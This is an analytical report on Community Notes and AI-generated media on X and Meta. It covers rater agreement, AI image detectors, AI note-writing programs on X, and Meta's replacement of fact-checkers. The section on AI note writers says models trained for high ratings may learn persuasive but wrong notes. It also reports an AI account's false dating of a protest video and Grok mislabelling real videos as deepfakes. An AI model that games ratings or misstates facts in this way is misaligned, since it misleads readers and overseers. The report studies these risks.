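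Chrysidis and colleagues say that AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly once flagged". They measured speed by the number of notes needed to get a verdict, not by time. AI videos needed an average of 1.26 notes, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned videos. They don't report how long the ratings took. If reposting halves every 6.25 hours, as in the calculation for notes in general, about 71% of an AI video's reposts would have happened before anyone wrote a note, compared with 64% for a miscaptioned video.

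### Why raters agree about AI video

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media still contain visible flaws, and that pointing out these flaws settles whether an item is AI-generated. They also suggest that outside tools give raters a common standard of evidence.

Another of their results raises doubts about how long the flaws will last. The team combined all 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 with the same number of authentic but miscaptioned images. Three specialised detectors and three general AI models judged each picture without seeing the post or the note. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right 70% of the time, and the specialised detectors 58% to 62%. All six caught a smaller share of the AI images over time. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, which had helped to label the images, fell from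 82% to 62%. The programs mistook real pictures for fakes about as often as before.

If newer images have fewer flaws for software to find, they probably have fewer for people too. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) wrote that more realistic AI content was becoming harder to debunk. But the detector test covered only images, and the extra agreement was on video, so the test doesn't settle the question. It would be better to test whether raters' agreement about AI video has fallen as the generators improved. CONVEX could be used for this, but its published rates combine all the years.

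Subject matter might also explain some of the agreement, since X displays notes on uncontroversial subjects far more often. If many AI videos are jokes or show animals or celebrities, raters would agree on notes about them more easily than on notes about a miscaptioned clip of a riot, however visible the AI videos' flaws were. Chrysidis and colleagues did not adjust for subject.

### Notes that cite a chatbot

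Tools explain less of the agreement than one might expect, since only 9.5% of the notes on AI-generated images and 12.3% of those on AI-generated video named a specific AI system. Contributors may have used one without saying so, however. Some of the notes that named a system were probably identifying the program that made the picture or clip, while others linked to a chatbot's answer as evidence. Grok, X's own chatbot, accounted for 47% of the mentions of AI systems in the image notes and 39% in the video notes, but it also generates pictures, so not all of these mentions cited it as evidence.

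A chatbot's verdict on whether a picture is AI-generated is weak evidence. In the image test, Grok 4.1 Fast identified 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly labeled 21% of the authentic ones as AI. About 71% of its "AI" verdicts would be correct if half the pictures people asked about were AI-generated, but only about one in five would be correct if one in ten pictures were. Stronger models have appeared since, and a chatbot with web search, which this test didn't allow, may find where a picture came from.

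Grok also relies on Community Notes. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, analyzed more than 100,000 posts in which people asked Grok about the first three days of the Israel–Iran war in June 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). The lab found that Grok referred to Community Notes when people asked it to check a claim, which made its answers more consistent, though Grok still contradicted itself. If a contributor cites Grok in a note, Grok can therefore later cite that note to somebody else as if it were independent confirmation.

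According to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, Grok labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. This fuelled rumours about his whereabouts.

Watermarks are firmer evidence. During the same war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, shared a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to an American radar site in Qatar. According to TechBriefly (2026), which summarised work by the BBC's verification team, Google's SynthID tool found a watermark showing that the image had been created or altered with a Google product. The image was based on a genuine satellite picture of a naval base in Bahrain. But a missing watermark proves little, because the image may have come from another company's generator.

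### Smaller accounts and wider spread

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a helpful note. They used Gemma 3 to read the notes and found that 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) contained AI-generated content.

| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
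| Average number of followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Posts about politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| Posts about entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Posts rated low in believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |

The AI-generated posts came from smaller and newer accounts, though a few very large accounts raised both averages. After adjusting for subject, media type, follower count and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated posts received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views.

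The language model Gemma 3 rated how believable the posts were, using a prompt that described every post as misleading. Three people then compared pairs of posts and mostly agreed with its ratings. This is reasonable evidence that the AI-generated posts looked less plausible to somebody who already knew they were misleading. It is weaker evidence of how they look to a person scrolling through a feed without that warning.

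### The fakes that nobody noticed

Both datasets contain only posts on which someone wrote a note, and Drolsbach and colleagues included only those with a note that raters found helpful. They acknowledge that some AI-generated posts probably went undetected. Fakes that fool every contributor are missing from both datasets, so neither can show how often this happens.

This could affect each of the main results. AI-generated posts may seem less believable because the believable ones escaped detection. Wack and colleagues' results on vaccine posts suggest the same is true of other misinformation, but the effect may be stronger for AI because a fabricated video may have no original that contributors can search for, as they can with a miscaptioned video.

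The extra spread could also be partly a selection effect. Few contributors see a post from a small account unless it spreads widely, so AI posts from small accounts may get a note mainly when they have gone viral. Adjusting for follower count doesn't remove this problem, because the small accounts' unpopular fakes are missing from the data.

The high rate of agreement on AI video is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI videos have obvious flaws, contributors write notes on 240 of those, and X displays 40% of the notes. Contributors notice none of the other 700. The success rate would be 40%, although only 96 of the 1,000 videos (9.6%) have a visible note. If better generators then cut the number of obviously flawed videos to 100, contributors would write 80 notes and X would display 32. The success rate would still be 40%, but the share of videos with a visible note would have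 fallen by two-thirds.

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a list of falsehoods. ProPublica did so with about 2,000 posts that repeated debunked claims in the first month of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, and found that about 80% had no note. NewsGuard's study of the 2026 midterm elections used the same approach, and the reported figure was 93.1% without a note. That figure probably counts posts rather than distinct claims, because the 13 corrected posts that The Straits Times reported would be 6.9% of about 188. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, whose report gave the figure, did not explain the calculation. Both lists mix AI-generated content with other falsehoods, and both depend on what professionals had debunked. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for AI video alone.

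### Notes during the war in Iran

Wirtschafter used Community Notes to estimate how much AI-generated content was circulating during the 2026 war. She found that more than 5,000 notes mentioned AI in the first weeks. Such notes made up about 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 American election. When she wrote in April 2026, their share had been about 7% to 8% for two months.

These figures come from a keyword search that included "bot" and "palm" (an old Google model), so it could have counted notes about spam accounts or Palm Beach. If Wirtschafter used the same keywords throughout, the increase is more reliable than the figures themselves. She also warns that a note mentioning AI doesn't prove that AI made the content. Some people dismiss inconvenient real footage as AI, and researchers documented cases in which amateur investigators used detection tools to reject authentic images of the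 war.

The share of all notes that raters found helpful fell over the same period. Wirtschafter argues that volunteer systems are badly suited to emergencies. A company can move its own staff to a crisis, but it can't control how many volunteers turn up, and the ranking formula requires as much agreement as in quiet times.

In March 2026, X linked Community Notes to the payments it makes to users. 404 Media quoted Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X would find these posts through Community Notes or through traces that AI tools leave in a file. Both methods miss many posts, because people can remove the traces and most notes never appear. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism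 and disinformation, later told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI-generated content about the war, according to a report on Channels TV. The rule also makes mistaken notes more harmful, because a person who posted genuine footage could lose income.

### One note for many copies

The BBC's verification team found one AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts, which together had tens of millions of views. Writing and rating a separate note for each post would be impractical.

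On 30 May 2023, X began testing notes attached to images rather than to individual posts. Social Media Today explained that contributors with a Writing Impact of at least 10 could mark a note as being about the image, and the note would then appear on recent and future posts with a matching image. Social Media Today also reported that X extended the feature to video that September and gave AI-generated clips as one use for it.

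Showing the same note on every post that contains a given image or video works better for AI-generated media than for miscaptioned media. A note saying that a video is AI-generated is true wherever the video appears, but a note explaining that a clip dates from 2015 is pointless under a post that already gives the right date.

The main limitation is that a note reaches only the copies the software recognises. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* quoted the Community Notes team's warning that the matching would "err on the side of precision", so it would miss some copies that looked the same to a person. After the launch, ProPublica found the same debunked image with a note in one post and without one in others. Generative AI makes this harder because someone can generate ten versions of the same missile strike, and a note on one won't necessarily appear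 on the others.

Meta is more cautious about copying notes to identical or nearly identical posts. According to its *Community Notes* page, it does so only if enough contributors agree that the note belongs there. This should prevent some wrong matches, but it takes more of the contributors' time.

Laprevotte's alternative display rule is one of two 2026 proposals for getting more out of raters' work. It compares a note with earlier notes, which he calls precedents. These can be about any subject, so the rule doesn't copy an old note onto a new post. Used alongside X's own system, it would have displayed 39% more notes. When both systems displayed a note, the new rule did so first 69% of the time. Laprevotte doesn't give separate results for AI-generated media.

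Arora and colleagues tested copying notes from X to Bluesky, but only for written claims. After removing notes about the poster's identity, they had 864 pairs of an English post and a helpful note. They dropped 398 of these (46%) because the notes depended on attached media, including notes about AI-generated images and video. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about such media, though the number dropped shows how large a part of the problem it is. On the written claims, their system found 70% of the Bluesky posts that they knew deserved a note, at a cost of about $151 per million posts scanned.

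Matching claims might still help with AI video. Image-matching software would treat ten generated clips of the same invented missile strike as different, but their captions would probably make much the same claim. A system could use the captions to find the clips and then ask raters whether the note fits. Arora and colleagues' system would first need to be more accurate, because a wrong match could label a real video as AI-generated.

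It is also unclear how much a note helps someone who has already watched the video. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* reports that researchers know little about how well notes and labels work on visual disinformation. Drolsbach and colleagues call for studies of whether corrections affect the sharing of AI-generated posts differently from the sharing of other misinformation.

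## AI programs that write Community Notes

Contributors typically took more than 11 hours to write the first note on an AI-generated image or video, but a program could draft one far sooner. In July 2025, X announced that developers could build such programs, which it calls AI note writers. The first began operating that September. X tells raters when a note comes from an AI account but applies the same bridging rule to it as to any other note.

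### Earning the right to write

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, describe the process for admitting AI programs as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new program starts by writing practice notes that nobody rates, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Enough of them must also score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note answers the post's claim without giving an opinion. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish a note, and 19 were still active.

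After that, the number of notes a program may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes.

The hit rate calculation mostly leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A program with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Calculated the same way, 10.4% of human contributors' notes become Helpful and 9.0% become Not Helpful, and the difference is a hit rate of 1.4%. X's formula would allow a program with that record about five notes a day.

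Programs pick posts from lists that X compiles from users' behaviour, such as requests for a note or replies asking Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list contains about 430 posts a day, each of which several people have asked about, and the longest contains about 24,000. Posts reach the longest list sooner, at a median age of 3 hours compared with 10, but a much smaller share of them need a note, so X reserves that list for programs with a good record.

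### Why people keep the final decision

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) support letting programs draft notes while people rate them, arguing that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, not who drafted it. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. If they are right, programs can do much of the writing without making the system less legitimate, as long as a varied group of people rates the notes. Readers may not know whether a program wrote a note anyway, since the AI label appears on the rating form and on the note's own page.

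Li and colleagues also wanted to train models on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the system would use those predictions to estimate the draft's note intercept. The writing model would then learn to produce drafts with higher intercepts. The researchers recognized that a model trained for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style.

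Some of the same researchers had already tried a more modest use of AI, called Supernotes. Unlike AI note writers, it relied on research that people had already done. According to Laprevotte, the researchers had found that X never displayed a note on 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one. Their system combined the existing notes on a post into a new one and used a model to predict how helpful raters would find it. They tested it on recruited participants rather than on X.

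### A test on the live platform

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the first field evaluation. In Li and Bakker's program, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program skipped 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

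X displayed 13.1% of the program's notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the program was at a disadvantage because it could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the program's. Late notes attract fewer ratings (a median of 22 here, compared with 51), and the ranking formula holds back notes with few ratings.

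Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and the gap was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters it was only about 0.01, and the main model implies that those furthest to the right scored the AI notes lower. The average percentages in each group support Li and Bakker's description of the AI notes as better rated across the political spectrum, but the advantage is concentrated among moderates, and the bridging rule also needs support from people who are further apart politically.

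They then recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a real but small difference given that a note needs 0.40 to appear. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

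The reasons that raters ticked point to an advantage for the AI notes in sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found them more accurate. Raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58% against 51%) and criticised them as argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). They marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often, at 24% and 23% of critical ratings.

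Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The program had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that it had no specialised tools for detecting such content, and suggest adding reverse image search or Google's SynthID.

### Twice the display rate, on different posts

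In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) found a much larger advantage for AI. Purnell examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 (7.4%). X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The study comes from the R Street Institute, a think tank that argues for light regulation, and it recommends that the United States avoid European-style content moderation rules.

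Part of this gap is unrelated to the quality of the notes. About 18% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI accounts can't write them. Excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.9%. AI accounts also write only on posts that users have already questioned, where a note is more likely to appear. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's experiment, people's notes appeared 18.0% of the time, the same rate that Purnell found for AI. The choice of posts could therefore explain most of the difference.

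Purnell also found that AI accounts labelled posts as manipulated media three times as often as people did (39% of notes against 13%), and took this as a sign that AI is naturally good at detecting altered images and video. But the note's writer chooses that label, so these figures measure how often the programs applied it, not how often they were right. Li and Bakker's result on AI-generated content gives a reason to doubt their accuracy.

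As in the field evaluation, the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. One rejected note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) reports that notes from an early program had more than 700,000 views in three weeks. According to Purnell, the first version of Young's program wrote too many poor notes, and a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved it.

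### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X began testing another arrangement, in which an experienced contributor can ask Grok to draft a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok may then write a new version, which gets new ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

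Feedback improved the notes, with the last version scoring higher on average than the first. Notes that went through seven or more versions improved most, though their scores often dipped along the way. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticized a source, the highest rate for any type of suggestion, and 1.2% of those that offered a moral or personal opinion, the lowest. In about 5% of the suggestions, people objected to using AI in Community Notes at all.

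Very few of these notes reached the public, however. The table sets their display rate beside those from the other studies.

| Study | AI notes | Human notes | Collaborative Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, one program, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| Purnell, all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| De and colleagues, notes since the launch of Collaborative Notes | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

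Even if the 1.8% counts every version separately, it amounts to no more than about 3% of the posts. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and ratings don't carry over from one version to the next. De and colleagues suggest counting the ratings of earlier versions.

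The low rate may also reflect the posts themselves. Of those with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note, perhaps because they were hard to check or few people saw them. The participants had also cast more ratings than people who rated other notes, an average of 936 each compared with 252, and their views were more polarised. De and colleagues found that suggestions from the most partisan raters were associated with smaller improvements.

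### Who writes the notes now

AI accounts went from a novelty to the main source of visible notes in about eight months. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) gave an early count, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, has tracked the share since. Miller and colleagues give the figure for June 2026.

| Period | Share of displayed notes | Writers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
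| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% | Eight AI accounts | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | All AI accounts | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | All AI accounts | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% | Eight AI accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52% | X's own program | Miller and colleagues |

The AI share of notes reached 58.8% on 5 May in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, which also counts Collaborative Notes. Purnell had expected AI accounts to write 10% to 20% of all notes by the middle of 2026, but X's program alone wrote 41% in June.

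In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. X calls its program the Community Writer and runs it through several accounts. Indicator's description in May of the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers was therefore largely wrong. Purnell had argued against state regulation partly because individuals and other small operators ran the most productive AI accounts. That argument is much weaker if X's accounts were already among the leaders by March.

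The Community Writer draws on the same lists as other programs and is subject to the same limits, and X has published its code. But X has long presented Community Notes as an alternative to corrections by a platform, and its own program now drafts half of the corrections that readers see.

### Faster drafts for the same raters

Speed was one of the main reasons for letting programs write Community Notes. Purnell found that AI and human notes both took a median of about six hours from writing to verdict, so any gain has to come from writing the note earlier. Li and Bakker's program usually wrote later than people did. But by June 2026, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and somebody else had proposed notes, not counting notes it later deleted.

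As a rough estimate, if a program finds a post after 3 hours and raters take another 6 to reach a verdict on its note, the note would appear after about 9 hours, compared with the 15-hour median in earlier data. If reposts halve every 6.25 hours, about 63% of them would have happened by then, instead of 82%. That is a useful gain, though most of the sharing would still happen before the note appeared.

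Programs have also widened coverage. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, before AI accounts started. For 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June, no human had proposed one. Yet NewsGuard found no note on most of the false claims it tracked before the November midterms. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged a ballot count in Los Angeles. People and programs both submitted notes on it, but none passed the rating process, which requires agreement that more drafts can't produce.

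The number of raters also limits how many notes can be displayed. Of the notes still awaiting a verdict, 54% have fewer than the ten ratings they need. The Community Writer uses fewer ratings by predicting which posts and drafts will succeed and by deleting notes whose early ratings are poor. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three. As a result, it produced 52% of the displayed notes in June with 22% of the ratings. Early deletion could remove a good note whose first raters happened to be hostile, although the program does take raters' viewpoints into account.

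Purnell's estimate of the money saved is less convincing. Purnell values each AI note at an hour of an editor's time, for a total of $1.7 million, but that total includes the 82% of notes that X had not displayed. The displayed notes alone would be worth about $313,000, less than half of Purnell's $646,500 estimate for the time volunteers spent rating AI notes.

Purnell also proposes AI raters, whose ratings would count less than people's, with different models representing different political views. That would relieve the shortage but weaken the main safeguard. The test in which nine language models were worth about two independent votes suggests that AI raters would make many of the same mistakes as each other, and they could easily make the same mistakes as the programs that write the notes.

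### Fewer human writers

Li and colleagues worried that people would stop writing notes once programs could write them at scale. Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month had fallen by 8.4%, even though the Japanese-language community grew. The programs arrived only in September, so they can't explain most of a decline during 2025. Purnell found that people kept writing about 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month through February 2026.

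The later figures look worse. Suppose X displayed 100 notes a day before AI accounts arrived and 186 a year later. If AI accounts still wrote at least 52% of them, people wrote at most 89. The number of displayed notes written by people has therefore probably fallen by a tenth or more, though this may be because programs now write notes sooner than people do, not because people have stopped contributing.

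Miller and colleagues assume that people who saw a helpful AI note decided they had no reason to write another. This is plausible, and avoiding duplicate notes is an efficient use of volunteers. But the right to write notes is the main reward for rating them. If writing starts to seem pointless, some people may stop rating as well, and the AI programs depend on their ratings.

People are also still needed for what programs do badly. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues say that human writers often do best on fast-moving or subtle subjects. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's program struggled to find evidence and had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. Programs also rely on professionals for sources, and Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes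 were among those that AI accounts cited most in Purnell's data. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who saw AI note writers as supporting their work, not replacing it.

### Mistakes that many notes share

A program can repeat the same mistake across many notes, whereas human writers make different mistakes from one another. Most of the large programs also rely on Grok models. The Community Writer drafts with two versions of Grok, Collaborative Notes use it, and Li and Bakker's program used it for research. Grok also relies on Community Notes, which could reinforce its errors.

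Human raters have kept faulty AI drafts from the public, including some CJR found that assumed Donald Trump was no longer president. But a draft can do harm before rating is finished. In October 2025, an AI account wrote that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was current, and X never displayed the note. Screenshots of it still spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

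It is harder to know how often raters approve a wrong note. Raters usually judge a note by its wording and sources, and models can learn to improve both. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok that X trained on what contributors had found helpful, much as Li and colleagues proposed. In Purnell's much larger sample, as in Li and Bakker's, raters liked the sources in AI notes more than those in human notes but were just as likely to call the AI notes incorrect.

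Some safeguards exist against polished but false notes. Li and Bakker found that their program cited outlets with better records for factual reporting than people did. The Community Writer compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the cited page, and if a note says that a video is out of context, the source should contain the same video. A reputable source may still not support the note's claim, and only a rater who opens the link will notice. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it, so that raters see the weak points before they decide.

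### Is it still crowd judgement?

People still decide which notes X displays, and their requests help determine which posts the programs see. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes, and the ratings support this. But contributors also used to find the evidence and write the corrections. Software now does both for about half of the visible notes, leaving the crowd to accept or reject its drafts.

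Resnick and colleagues found that panels do better when their members search separately than when they read the same links. Raters who judge a note by the sources it cites are more like the panelists who read the same links, and adding more raters won't reveal evidence that the draft left out. This was already true of notes written by people, but habits and blind spots vary between human authors, while a single program that writes half of the notes has the same ones every time.

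None of the studies of AI note writers checked whether the notes were true. The audit in which medical professionals checked vaccine notes dates from 2024, before the first AI account joined. A similar audit of displayed notes, comparing those written by people with those written by programs on the same subjects, would show whether raters are selecting accurate drafts or only well-written ones.

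## Meta's replacement of fact-checkers with Community Notes

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump began his second term, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and let users write notes instead. Joel Kaplan, who had just become Meta's policy chief, said on television that the fact-checkers had shown "too much political bias", according to Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025). Fact-checkers disputed this and pointed to regular outside reviews of their work. Meta began testing notes in March, and three weeks later it published the first ones and closed the American fact-checking programme.

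Meta based its system on X's open-source code and uses the same bridging rule. Unlike X, Meta doesn't let AI programs submit notes, though contributors may use AI to help write them. TikTok has introduced its own version, called Footnotes, in the United States.

### What changed for a misleading post

The table draws on Meta's *Community Notes* page and the Oversight Board's March 2026 policy opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions.

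| | Professional fact-checking | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses posts | Fact-checkers, who give priority to timely and consequential claims | Contributors, who can also see other users' requests |
| Who decides | The fact-checking organisation | Contributors who usually disagree |
| Opinions and politicians' posts | Exempt | Eligible |
| Effect on the post's reach | Meta may show it to fewer people and stop recommending it | None |
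| What readers see | A notice with the fact-checkers' rating | A label below the post that opens a note of up to 500 characters, with a source |
| Near-identical copies | Software can add the label automatically | Contributors must agree that the note fits |
| Author's remedy | Appeal against the rating | Review by other contributors |

Meta changed both who judges a post and what happens to it afterwards, though it could have changed only one. It objects to the "punitive consequences" of the old programme, but Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) points out that Meta, not the fact-checkers, deleted posts and punished accounts, under its own rules. Meta could have kept the fact-checkers' explanations and dropped the penalties.

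The Oversight Board welcomed the lighter treatment as better for free expression. Notes don't reduce a post's reach, so a wrong note does less damage than a wrong fact-check, which could shrink the audience of a true post. But a false post can also keep spreading after it gets a correct note. Meta partly makes up for this by alerting people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared. People who only saw the post get no alert.

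### Meta's figures

Meta's system started slowly. By September 2025, according to Social Media Today, Meta had admitted more than 250,000 contributors, of whom about 70,000 were active. They had written 15,000 notes, and Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organisation, told the Oversight Board that Meta had published only 900 of them.

A year later, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026. The 50,000 are almost certainly published notes. If the figure included every note written and Meta still published 6% of them, about 3,000 would have appeared, fewer than half the number that Indicator collected in one month that autumn.

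Meta also says that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the fact-checking programme. A spokesperson put the average at 240 notes a day, which implies about 120 a day before. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares this with the European Union, where Meta's own reports show that it put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, or about 135,000 a day.

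The most likely explanation for the difference is that Meta's software copied fact-checkers' labels. Once a fact-checker had debunked a claim, the software could label every matching post it found. If the American programme had copied labels at close to the European rate, 240 notes a day could not be double its output, so Meta is probably comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies. Meta can reuse notes, so Mündges overstates the problem in saying that every duplicate must go through the whole notes process. But the need for contributors' approval is still a serious handicap against pages that publish the same invented story hundreds of times.

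### Indicator's two audits

In September 2026, Indicator checked how many of the social media posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 also had a community note (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine, the health benefits of nicotine pouches and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

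This is good evidence that Meta's contributors weren't correcting the same posts as AFP. It is weaker evidence about their coverage of falsehoods in general, because they may have corrected many posts that AFP never examined. The test also covers only one fact-checking service and one of Meta's three platforms. It includes the programme's first months, when Meta had published very few notes, so the current rate may be higher than 3%. Meta replied that its programme is much younger than X's and needs time.

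The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. Meta had told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, but by November it offered only a web page linking to about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that the page drew on a fuller feed and used it to collect 6,519 notes published between 4 October and 3 November. That is about 210 a day, close to Meta's average of 240, which suggests that he collected most of them.

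Mantzarlis then used an AI model, Claude Haiku, to identify notes about American politics. It classified 1,669 notes, about a quarter, as political, and the share was higher on Threads and Facebook than on Instagram. He checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of them. A 10% error rate could mean about 650 misclassified notes, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the total.

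Relatively few of the political notes corrected elected officials, but the old programme would have produced none, because Meta did not let fact-checkers check officials' posts. Mantzarlis found that, rather than checking facts, many notes gave opinions or context that readers didn't need. Meta's rules allow this, since a note may contain any background that contributors find useful. The count of 50,000 notes therefore includes many that corrected nothing, so comparing it with a count of fact-checks makes the new system look better than it is.

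The feed contains only notes that raters approved. Researchers can examine X's rejected notes and individual ratings, but nobody outside Meta can yet examine Meta's.

### The test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public will not see notes during the test, and professional fact-checking continues. Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, is not included. Meta says that once it is confident that notes work well, it will consider publishing them in these countries and moving away from fact-checkers. The company gave no timetable, according to AFP's report in the Buenos Aires Times, *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

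Meta also hasn't said what would count as Community Notes working well. Mündges points out that the announcement doesn't specify what share of notes would have to appear, how quickly, or how many viral falsehoods they would have to cover. Without such a standard, it is hard to see what result would lead Meta to keep its fact-checkers.

In March, the Oversight Board had advised Meta against starting notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. In countries with repressive governments, it advised Meta to wait until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. The Board also worried about places where the main conflicts don't follow a single divide. One expert told it that the formula might separate contributors by their feelings about a football star, if that best explained their ratings. A note could then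 win support from people who disagreed about football but shared a prejudice against the same minority.

The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets professional standards, says that Meta is ignoring this advice. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports that the network named Venezuela, El Salvador, Ecuador and Nicaragua, where the government arbitrarily detains dissidents. Meta did not address the criticism directly, saying only that its fact-checking programme had not changed for now.

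The test doesn't clearly break the Board's advice, because the Board wanted Meta to test notes in each country before launching them. Hiding the notes prevents misleading ones from doing harm, but it doesn't protect the contributors. Someone in Nicaragua who signs up now has to trust Meta's safeguards, and the Board said in March that it could not tell whether they were strong enough.

In its reply to the Board, *Community Notes PAO* (updated in June), Meta agreed to follow the advice "in part". It said it would take the Board's criteria into account and report on its progress, but it did not commit to excluding any particular kind of country.

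In its March opinion, the Board raised serious doubts about relying on notes alone, but it said that Meta had not asked it to compare the two systems and made no recommendation on whether to keep fact-checking. News reports have nonetheless described the Board as warning since March that notes cannot replace fact-checkers. The Board took a clear position only after the Latin American announcement, when it urged the company "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking" in a statement quoted in Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

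### AI-generated media

Meta deals with AI-generated media mainly by labelling it. Users must disclose when they have used AI to make realistic video or audio. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) compared versions of the company's rules and found that in July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the list of content it removes to the list it labels. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections.

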